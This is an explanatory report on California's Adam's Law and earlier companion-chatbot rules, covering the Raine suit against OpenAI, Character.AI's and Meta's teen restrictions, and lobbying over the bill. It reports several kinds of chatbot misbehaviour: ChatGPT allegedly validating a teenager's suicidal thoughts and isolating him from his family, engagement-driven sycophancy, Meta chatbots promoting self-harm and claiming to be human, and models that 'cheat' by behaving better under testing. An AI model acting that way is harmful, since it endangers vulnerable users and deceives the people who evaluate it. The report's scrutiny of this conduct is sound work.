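# How Pinterest and other companies have responded to Adam's Law, California's rules on companion chatbots and children

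## Companion chatbots, the death of Adam Raine and California's first law

Adam's Law is a California statute that sets child-safety duties for companion chatbots, which are AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can keep up something like a relationship with their users. California enacted it as Senate Bill 1119 on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Some companies restricted what teenagers could do with their chatbots before the law passed, and others have since begun preparing for it. Pinterest endorsed the law the day it was enacted and said that the company does not build companion AI.

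Pinterest is a San Francisco company whose app and website let people search for pictures and save them to themed collections, often to plan a room or an outfit. Hundreds of millions of people use it each month, and Americans aged 13 or older can open an account.

### What a companion chatbot is

Some apps openly sell companionship. The state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave Replika, Character.AI and Nomi as examples in *SB 1119* (2026), its analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law. Users choose or build a character, often with a visual avatar, and talk to it as a friend, romantic partner, mentor or therapist. Some apps add voice, pictures and video, and some send notifications that restart conversations the user has left.

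ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, which people use for tasks such as homework, programming and writing letters, but the committee's analysts wrote that they can also be companions. Many such systems write in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and often agree with the user. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has said that ChatGPT can "act like a friend".

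Much of what makes a chatbot feel like a companion comes from memory and flattery. With memory switched on, a chatbot carries details from earlier conversations into later ones, so a quarrel with a parent that a teenager mentions on Monday may come up again on Thursday. Adam's Law calls this persistent conversational memory. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, comes from training, because developers adjust a model according to which answers people rate highly, and people tend to like being agreed with. Cheng and colleagues, whose 2026 paper in *Science* the Assembly committee cited, found that AI answers approved of users' conduct 49% more often on average than people's answers did, even where the conduct was deceptive or harmful. Users also trusted the flattering systems more and wanted to go on using them. A company therefore has a commercial reason to leave the trait in place,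 whether or not it sells the product as a companion. Replika and ChatGPT differ more in marketing and settings than in their underlying technology.

In a 2026 paper on "artificial intimacy" that the committee quoted at length, Fraser and colleagues describe chatbot users who value comfort without judgement at any hour and who know that no person is there. The researchers worry that a relationship that demands nothing in return may crowd out human ones, particularly for young people who are still learning how relationships work.

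Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 and reports in *Social AI Companions* that 72% had tried a companion chatbot and 52% used one regularly. The group advocates closing companions to everyone under 18, but its findings are mixed. A third of the teenage users had taken a serious matter to a companion instead of a person, while 80% spent more time with real friends. The Minnesota Attorney General's report of February 2025 gives a lower figure: roughly half of teenagers used companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily. Surveys like these do not agree on what counts as a companion, which may explain part of the gap.

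### Adam Raine and the lawsuit against OpenAI

Adam Raine lived with his family in Orange County. He played basketball, read avidly and was thinking about a medical career, according to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), in which his parents' lawyers announced their suit. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Over several months, his parents say, he began to confide in it about anxiety, then about feeling that life was meaningless, and eventually about suicide. He died in April 2025.

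Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, and Altman personally, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. They bring claims for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the maker took reasonable care.

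The parents allege that OpenAI built GPT-4o, the version Adam used, to hold users' attention through constant validation. They allege that ChatGPT affirmed his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also say OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market despite clear safety problems, and they expect to show that the company's safety team objected to the release.

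OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing of 25 November 2025, it called Adam's death a tragedy but said it "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. On the same day, the company published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), in which it promised to argue such cases with care and respect for the people involved. The two sides' factual claims are not wholly incompatible, because a chatbot can refer a user to a helpline many times and still continue the conversation that prompted the referral.

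On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the Raines' suit to be coordinated with 11 others against OpenAI, so that a single judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which also paused all 12 cases until they had a coordinating judge. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, as MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

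The number of suits has kept growing. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen in July, when lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon. By 1 December there were 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). The families' central question, whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible at all, was still open that day, according to *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (KQED, 2026). The Raines' allegations remain unproven.

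Much in these lawsuits depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law and leave the families to prove carelessness. The families argue that particular design choices are defects, just as a faulty brake is. Their lawyers' petition for coordination, attached to the Superior Court's order, lists these choices: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, pressure towards longer exchanges, and availability at all hours. Although ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, the features listed are much like those of a companion chatbot.

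### SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law

Governor Gavin Newsom announced the signing of SB 243 on 13 October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, in *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025). The law, by Senator Steve Padilla, took effect on 1 January 2026. It matters to everything that came later, because the drafters of Adam's Law took over its definition of a companion chatbot. That definition, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has several parts:

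- "an artificial intelligence system with a natural language interface": software that works out from its input what to produce, and that people address in ordinary speech or writing.
- "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs": answers that vary with what the user says and resemble a person's. A fixed menu of replies would presumably fall short.
- "capable of meeting a user's social needs": the test is what the system can do. The maker need not intend or advertise companionship, and the statute does not define "social needs".
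- "exhibiting anthropomorphic features": showing human traits, for instance a personality or professed feelings.
- "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions": the connection has to be capable of lasting beyond one conversation. The definition does not mention memory, but a chatbot that starts afresh every time would have trouble meeting this part.

The word "including" comes before the last two items, so it is not entirely clear whether a chatbot must have both or whether they are only examples of how a system might meet social needs. Either way, calling a product an assistant does not exclude it from the definition. The Assembly committee's reading is that the definition can cover ChatGPT and Gemini, and it might also cover a chatbot inside a shopping or social media app.

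The law excludes three kinds of bot. The first is bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. A shop's help bot that also chats about a customer's loneliness may lose this exemption because it is no longer used only for those purposes. The second is video-game bots that keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or hold a conversation on other unrelated topics. The third is stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship over several interactions nor produce answers likely to stir the user's emotions. A speaker running a modern conversational model could fail that condition. The law has no separate exclusion for general-purpose chatbots.

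The law applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, wherever the company is based. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is not one. Operators must also warn users that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors.

The main safeguard is a crisis protocol. An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include sending users who express suicidal thoughts a notification that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. From 1 July 2027, it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and the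 number of crisis referrals it made in the previous calendar year, without including personal information about users.

Referrals are easy to count, but the Raine case shows that the count may be a poor measure of whether users are protected. If OpenAI's figure is right, ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times before his death. SB 243 requires operators to prevent harmful content as well as refer users to help, but it largely leaves the design of the protocol to the company.

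For users whom the operator knows to be minors, it adds three duties:

1. The operator must disclose that the user is interacting with AI.
2. During a continuing conversation it must by default remind the user, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
3. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor directly to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

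All three duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. SB 243 doesn't require companies to find out users' ages, so a company that never asks may owe these protections to very few of its young users. On the day Newsom's office announced SB 243, it also listed AB 1043 among the bills he had signed. Under that law, operating systems and app stores will pass age information to apps. The third duty is also narrow because it does not clearly cover written sexual role-play that stops short of a direct instruction. SB 243 does not restrict memory or sycophancy, the features at the centre of the lawsuits, but Adam's Law later addressed both.

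Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The statute leaves duties under other laws intact, so an operator could meet every requirement and still face a suit like the Raines'. It is therefore hard to tell from product changes alone whether a company that added protections for teenagers in late 2025 was responding to the new statute or to the risk of such a suit.

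### The veto of AB 1064

A stricter bill, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, reached Newsom at the same time. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm or violence and engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Common Sense Media sponsored the bill, and its more than 20 supporters included the California Department of Justice, according to Bauer-Kahan's office in *Governor Newsom Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation*.

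AB 1064 was stricter than SB 243 and also took a different approach. SB 243 requires operators to maintain procedures and give notices, whereas AB 1064 would have made children's access depend on what the chatbot could foreseeably do. Developers cannot easily rule out a particular kind of answer from a language model in advance, so some companies might have concluded that the only safe course was to shut out everyone under 18.

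Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. Bauer-Kahan accused him of siding with "Big Tech" over bereaved families and promised to keep fighting. Newsom committed to developing a bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243 and let young people use AI safely and in age-appropriate ways.

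## August 2025 to summer 2026: companies restrict teenagers before the law exists

Within four months of the veto, two large chatbot companies had done or announced much of what AB 1064 would have required. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced in January 2026 that it would close its AI characters to teenagers worldwide. OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers and gave their parents some control over it. SB 243 required none of this, and Adam's Law did not yet exist. The companies seem to have been responding mainly to press investigations, lawsuits and regulators' questions, though some acknowledged this more openly than others.

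### Meta's chatbot rules

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set rules for the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta AI, the company's general-purpose assistant, and the other chatbots on its apps. The rules did bar chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

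People at Meta had approved the conduct in writing, so the company could hardly explain it as a chatbot producing answers that its developers had tried to prevent. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called the passages erroneous and contrary to Meta's policies, and acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta would not release the revised document, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the passages.

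Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, demanded in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 15 August that the company preserve its records and hand over documents to Congress (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). He also complained that Meta had retracted the rules only once they became public.

On 28 August, Common Sense Media (2025) published a risk assessment of Meta AI and recommended that nobody under 18 use it. Its researchers reported that the chatbots, which Meta offered to users as young as 13, readily promoted suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. The chatbots also ignored requests for support and claimed to be real people. The group had tested dedicated companion apps in April 2025 and given the same advice. Testers in such assessments look for failures, so their results are good evidence that a chatbot can produce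 dangerous answers but much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary teenager receives them.

At the end of August, Meta announced changes that its spokeswoman Stephanie Otway called "interim". According to The Decoder (2025), the company would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and to direct teenagers to professional help. It would also limit them to characters devoted to education and creativity, which excluded personas such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl".

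Otway conceded that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, but other statements from Meta were more defensive. The company said it had built in protections for teenagers "from the start" and was adding more "as an extra precaution", according to the BBC's *Meta to stop its AI chatbots from talking to teens about suicide*. Andy Burrows, head of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, found it "astounding" that Meta had made the chatbots available in the first place.

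Meta said it removed those passages after a reporter's questions, so their removal has the clearest cause of any change in this period. California's legislation played no visible part, since SB 243 was still a bill.

### OpenAI's parental controls

In September 2025, within weeks of the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT and promised to release them within 120 days. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, parents would be able to link their accounts to a teenager's, adjust the rules for how ChatGPT behaves towards teenagers, and turn its memory and conversation history on or off. The article presents the controls as a response to criticism, and the timing is consistent with that.

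The memory switch is most directly relevant to the lawsuits because it lets a parent remove one of the alleged defects while the teenager keeps using ChatGPT for homework.

The parental controls help only if a parent knows about them and links accounts with the teenager. A teenager whom ChatGPT had drawn away from his family, as the Raines allege of their son, might well resist linking accounts, and his parents might see no reason to insist.

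That autumn OpenAI also changed ChatGPT to respond better to users in distress, and reaffirmed a plan to let adults generate erotic content. Telling adults from teenagers becomes more important as a company's rules for the two groups diverge.

### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI lets people invent characters and publish them for others to talk to. It markets itself as "AI that feels alive", according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The company had been under pressure for longer than OpenAI. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, took his own life in February 2024, and his mother alleged in a lawsuit that he had become emotionally dependent on a *Game of Thrones* character on the app. Dawn (2026) also reports that the case involved Google, which in 2024 agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI and rehired its two founders.

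The family sued in October 2024, and on the same day Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop minors having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. For the next year, the company let teenagers keep using the app but filtered what the characters said to them.

It gave up that approach on 29 October 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes the plan, which had four parts:

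1. Users under 18 could chat for no more than two hours a day at first, and the company would lower the limit over the following weeks.
2. A new age-assurance system would sort users into age brackets.
3. By 25 November, open-ended chat would end for everyone under 18.
4. In its place, teenagers would be able to make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

In an open-ended chat, the user can write anything, the character replies, and the conversation has no natural end. A story or video ends, which presumably makes something like a friendship less likely to form. Teenagers would therefore still have the characters, but not the kind of conversation in which people become attached to them.

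Character.AI explained the decision in a press release, saying it had seen news reports and received questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter and how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Character.AI was allowing that the conversation itself might do harm, whatever its subject, whereas Meta's changes two months earlier assumed that a chatbot is safe for teenagers once it avoids certain subjects.

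The company did not name the regulators in that passage. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, had opened an inquiry in September into seven companies with such chatbots, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI. Texas's attorney general was also investigating Meta and others.

Character.AI did not include lawsuits among its reasons, although several families were suing it by then. A company defending itself in court may have good reason not to present a safety measure as a response to the claims against it. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, welcomed the decision, calling it "the only time in 30 years of litigation" that he had seen a company take responsibility in this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

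The need to comply with SB 243 doesn't explain the decision either. Newsom's office had announced the bill's signing only 16 days earlier, and Character.AI could have met the law's requirements for minors and still let teenagers chat. The company may have been anticipating a stricter law, since Newsom had promised another bill for 2026, but it gave other reasons.

SiliconANGLE reported that the change affected about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, or about two million people. The company was only then introducing its age-assurance system, so the figure probably depends heavily on the ages users had entered themselves. It would therefore leave out teenagers who had claimed to be adults. SiliconANGLE expected the minors to leave the app, though they could still use it for stories and videos.

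eSafety tells Australian parents that the ban on under-18s having open-ended chats with the characters took effect on 25 November 2025. It also lists a two-hour daily limit for the teenage version, so a cap that the company introduced for the transition appears to have survived in some form. The regulator still warns that young people could come across unsuitable material, because anyone can create a chatbot on the service.

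### Meta closes its AI characters to teenagers

Meta first planned to let parents decide, then adopted a similar restriction three months later. On 17 October 2025, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced three controls for parents in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). Parents would be able to turn off their teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see which topics the teenager had discussed with the characters or with Meta AI. They would not see the conversations themselves (Fortune, 2025), and they could not turn off Meta AI. Meta planned to introduce the controls early in 2026, starting with Instagram.

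Earlier that week, Meta had also begun to hold its chatbots to the standard of a film suitable for ages 13 and over. It first called its content settings for teenagers PG-13, after the American film rating. It later reached an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which runs the ratings, and reworded its posts to make clear that the association does not rate or endorse anything on Instagram.

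Meta had still not released the controls over characters when, on 23 January 2026, it added a notice to the October post saying that teenagers everywhere would lose access to the existing AI characters "in the coming weeks", until a new version was ready. The pause covered anyone who had given a teenage birthday, and anyone who claimed to be an adult but whom Meta's age-prediction technology classified as a teenager. They could still use Meta AI.

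Meta said it was building better characters and wanted the promised parental controls to apply to those. This makes some sense, because building controls for a product that is about to be replaced would be wasted work. But it does not explain why only teenagers had to wait while adults kept the old characters. Meta must have seen some reason to treat teenagers differently, but it did not give one in the notice.

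The pause came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children from its apps (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). A second trial, in a case brought by New Mexico's attorney general, was to begin in early February, and Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about its chatbots out of it, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). The trials are a likelier cause of the pause than SB 243, which had been in force for three weeks and did not require it, but this evidence does not prove that they caused it.

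In April 2026 Meta gave supervising parents in five countries, including the United States, a list of the topics their teenager had raised over the previous seven days with Meta AI, the assistant that teenagers could still use. According to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), a parent might see "Health and Wellbeing" and, beneath it, fitness, physical health or mental health. The list includes topics on which Meta AI declined to answer. A label such as "mental health" could prompt a parent to ask about it, but it does not show whether the teenager is worried about an exam or in danger.

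Meta addressed that gap in July with alerts about suicide and self-harm, which it describes in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). A separate AI system flags conversations in which a teenager seems to refer, even subtly, to hurting themselves. A person then reviews each one, and Meta alerts the supervising parent. Meta sends the alert even when the teenager's intention is unclear, and accepts that some will be false alarms. It was also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenager appears to be at imminent risk.

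The July announcement also shows Meta moving away from its rule of the previous August, when it trained its chatbots to avoid these subjects with teenagers. It had since asked more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenage mental health to judge Meta AI's answers to hundreds of prompts, and was using their feedback to make the assistant acknowledge teenagers' feelings and avoid ending conversations too abruptly. A chatbot that refuses to talk about suicide is unlikely to encourage it, but may turn away a teenager who has told nobody else.

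By July, SB 243 had been in force for half a year. The law's crisis protocol calls for helpline referrals like those Meta describes, but the law does not require alerts to parents. Meta mentions no California law in its October, April or July posts. It offered the new tools in several countries at once, so they do not look like a response to one state.

Meta does not seem to have released the redesigned characters in this period. By July 2026 it had not updated its January notice to say they were ready, and its spring and summer announcements were about the assistant. The pause, which Meta had called temporary, had by then lasted about six months.

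### A court order and a settlement

In August 2026 a New Mexico court went further than any of Meta's promises, though only for that state. A jury had found in March that Meta committed 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law, and on 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to take a list of measures. Two of these, according to PPC Land (2026), require Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults from prompting a chatbot to simulate such an interaction with a minor.

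Meta says it already trains Meta AI to refuse romantic conversations with teenagers, so for the assistant the first measure would mainly turn company policy into a legal duty. Meta would have to report to the court on its compliance twice a year for five years. Unlike the first measure, the second limits what adults can do with the product.

Biedscheid was unimpressed that Meta had argued at length in its defence that teenagers get around its safety tools, and had then "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended. But the order has no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026).

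Later that month, two weeks before California enacted Adam's Law, Meta settled with more than 50 other attorneys general for about $18 billion over ten years. It was the largest settlement over children's use of social media. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the terms, which include a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram for under-18s and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. None of the listed terms deals with AI characters. According to Gioino's *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026), New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said he had hoped for a nationwide version of his state's ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot interactions with minors.

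### Are age limits the right remedy?

An age limit restricts who may use a chatbot without changing how the chatbot behaves. After 25 November 2025, adults could still talk to the same Character.AI characters for as long as they liked. Sycophancy and pressure towards longer exchanges work on adults too. Character.AI's own statement lends some support to this criticism. If open-ended chat may affect teenagers badly even when the content filters work perfectly, it may also affect some adults badly.

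Character.AI has answered its critics by saying that its characters are fiction. After the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on troubling characters on the app, Gizmodo asked the company about them. A spokesperson replied that users create the characters for entertainment and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer that the character is not a real person. The company also pointed to its spending on safety and said it had already removed some of the characters.

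Disclaimers help people who might mistake a chatbot for a human, but they do much less for users who already know it isn't one, like those Fraser and colleagues describe. The slogan "AI that feels alive" also works against a disclaimer.

Teenagers can also avoid an age limit by switching apps. Meta made this argument about social media in its own defence when it called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the terms of its settlement, writing that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another". Teenagers are likely to do the same with companion chatbots, since one who loses a character on Instagram can look for another on a smaller app with weaker checks. This is an argument for a rule that binds every company instead of relying on each company's restraint.

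Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against harmful design in children's media, told Gioino that the Meta settlement was "too focused on offering parents tools rather than restricting harmful features". The same criticism could apply to the topic lists, the alerts and ChatGPT's memory switch. In April Meta reported that the number of American teenagers under parental supervision on its apps had more than doubled in a year, but did not give the total, so it is hard to tell how many families its chatbot tools reach.

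The best argument for age limits is that nobody yet knows which chatbot features harm children. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence against any single feature of social media will look weak, because the features cause harm in combination. If chatbots are similar, removing one trait, such as memory, may achieve little, and keeping children out altogether is more cautious. Outsiders can also check fairly easily whether a 15-year-old's account can open a chat, while it is much harder to measure whether a chatbot has become less flattering.

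Closing access has drawbacks for teenagers who were using companions harmlessly, and Common Sense Media's survey suggests that there are many of them. Few people propose shutting out adults, so any protection for adults has to come from how the companions are designed.

The limits of 2025 and 2026 also applied to only one kind of product. Character.AI and Meta closed their characters, the chatbots that most obviously offer companionship, to teenagers. Teenagers could still use Meta AI and ChatGPT, with filters and parental controls, although Adam Raine had confided in ChatGPT.

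## February to August 2026: what companies asked for while the bill was written

The bill that became Adam's Law covered general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. Many companies therefore had a stake in its wording, but few argued over it publicly in their own names. Trade associations wrote most of the objections. OpenAI had earlier backed a proposal of its own.

### The ballot measure

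In California, campaigners who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law directly to the voters. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the vetoed AB 1064, each proposed such a law on children and chatbots, and on 9 January 2026 they merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote it, the measure would have required age assurance, given parents control over their children's use of AI and banned advertising aimed at children. It also dealt with emotional dependency and simulated romance. Jim Steyer, the group's chief executive, called it "the strongest youth AI safety measure in the nation's history", quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026).

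Other child-safety groups disagreed, and on 18 March a coalition published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group that later supported SB 1119, complained of loopholes and serious limits on enforcement. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then paused the campaign and left the matter to the Legislature.

SB 1119 was meant to build on the initiative's framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That framework included age assurance, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy rules and audits. OpenAI therefore had some influence on the outline of Adam's Law before any lobbyist had commented on a draft. How much is hard to say, because Common Sense Media wrote the merged text and Newsom had promised a bill anyway.

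Senator Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February as a single sentence stating an intention to legislate on chatbots and children's safety, and the first full text followed on 25 March. Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan carried a parallel bill, AB 2023, until August, when they and Padilla became SB 1119's joint authors. CalMatters (2026), a Californian news organisation, publishes the bill's full record, including every version and vote.

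### The trade associations' objections

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended. Many of its complaints, which the Assembly committee summarised for a hearing on 1 July, were about duties it found too prescriptive or too vague to follow. It objected to yearly risk assessments for a specific product feature and to a ban on chatbots attempting to "diagnose or treat" a child, which it said did not separate harmful conduct from ordinary help. A chatbot might break such a rule by telling a child with a sore throat that it is probably a cold. The coalition also doubted that anyone could apply the bill's test of severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child", since children differ so much in age and resilience.

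The coalition called the penalties excessive. Public prosecutors could have sought punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and are added to any compensation, without showing that a child had been harmed. Each missed reminder that the chatbot was an AI would have counted as a separate violation.

The Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns against what it sees as excessive litigation, focused on the audits. It wrote that companies subject to European audit rules had spent millions of dollars on a small pool of qualified auditors and had to begin each new audit as soon as the last one ended. It also argued that auditors need clear standards, and that none exist for judging how a platform affects a child. The second argument has some merit, but much of what the bill required auditors to examine was simpler. For example, an auditor can check whether a company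 has set the required time limits and notices without first establishing how its platform affects children.

TechNet, a technology trade association, objected mainly to the overlap with SB 243. That law required a break reminder every three hours for known minors, while SB 1119 required notices "periodically". Companies would need two crisis protocols for the same conversation and have to apply two legal definitions of sexual material. A family could also sue under both laws. TechNet added that SB 243 had only just taken effect, so legislators had no evidence of whether it was working.

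TechNet also objected to how the bill treated general-purpose chatbots. Because SB 1119 borrowed SB 243's definition, a 17-year-old using an assistant for schoolwork would have the same default two-hour daily limit as a child talking to a romantic character. TechNet wanted each company's own risk assessment to determine the safeguards. The Chamber's coalition was also trying to loosen the risk assessments, so the two sets of requests together would have left the bill with fewer fixed rules and weaker risk assessments in their place.

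The American Innovators Network, which represents startups and developers, argued that yearly assessments and outside audits would cost small companies disproportionately. It also called the ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers too vague to obey and possibly unconstitutional. The bill then defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires with the primary purpose or effect of increasing engagement. A developer would struggle to tell whether a single friendly reply met that definition.

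### Complaints that the bill was too weak

The Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego School of Law, opposed the bill for the opposite reason. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) listed it among the opponents, alongside the Chamber and TechNet. The institute argued that no law could protect children adequately unless it stopped companies from emotionally manipulating them into coming back. It objected to a standard that covered only severe emotional harm. It also wanted the risk assessment rules to address "the AI cheating", presumably meaning a model that behaves better in tests than in use.

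By July the institute and a group called Parent Collective had moved to supporting the bill if it was amended. Both wanted it to include parts of a New York bill that built on AB 1064. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate emotional intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The Assembly committee, which Bauer-Kahan chaired, suggested that Padilla align his bill with New York's.

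Padilla told critics that the bill balanced children's safety against innovation. The amendments of 17 August addressed the criticism more specifically by replacing the sycophancy clause with a list of forbidden conduct. Companies would have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special relationship, encouraging the child to keep relying on it for emotional support or flattering the child excessively. The list partly met both sides' requests, since the Chamber's coalition had asked for bans on specific, identifiable conduct and the institute had asked for a ban on manipulation.

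The 17 August text also covered chatbots that express emotional attachment to a child. Amendments on 28 August removed that clause and added one against chatbots claiming to be "capable of emotion". The difference may be small in practice, because a chatbot that tells a child "I missed you" expresses attachment and arguably also claims to have a feeling.

CalMatters' list of registered positions includes the institute as a supporter, while Parent Collective still opposed the bill on the day of the final vote. Excluding repeated names, the list has 20 supporters and nine opponents. It includes none of the large chatbot companies, so the record rarely shows which company wanted which change.

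### How the text changed

Much of the bill changed in its last two weeks. The table compares the text that the Assembly committee considered in July with the two August versions, the second of which became law.

| Provision | 25 June | 17 August | 28 August (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to avoid unreasonable risk of harm to minors | None | Included | None |
| Risk assessment | Every year | By 1 July 2027, then before each new or substantially modified chatbot | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
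| Outside audit | Every year, once the Attorney General had set rules for auditors | By 1 July 2027, then at least every two years | By 1 January 2029, then every two years; companies with revenue under $500 million exempt until 2032 |
| What the Attorney General receives | Full audit report | Full audit report | Summary; full report on request, for cause |
| Attorney General's yearly public report | From 2028 | None | None |
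| Punitive damages | For prosecutors and families | For families only | None |
| Default setting for memory | Conversations deleted within 48 hours | No memory and no processing of personal information | No memory, with some leeway for users of 16 and 17 |
| Default setting for push notifications | Off at night and in school hours | Off | Off |

The general duty was in the bill for only 11 days, but it could have mattered more than anything else in the table. It would have made a company responsible for any unreasonable risk of the harms the bill covered, including risks from features legislators hadn't foreseen, and families could have sued over a breach. Under the enacted text, families can sue only over specified duties, such as the crisis protocol and the default settings, and a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

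Other changes on 28 August also favoured companies. The previous version required them to alert a linked parent within 12 hours if they knew, or should have known, that a child had discussed suicide or self-harm. In the final version, this duty applies to a credible and imminent threat, and the company can offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line instead of alerting the parent. The final version also drops a plan to give outside researchers access to audit data. Under its new wording, a chatbot already in use when the duties begin seems to need no risk assessment until its maker substantially changes it.

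The daily limit of two hours and the session limit of one hour stayed in the bill from the first full text to the last, despite TechNet's objections. The default on notifications became stricter in August. Wicks said in *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, that the authors had negotiated for months and "held the line on the essential safeguards". That is fair for the default settings but less accurate for enforcement, where the authors gave up a good deal.

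### Whose requests the authors accepted

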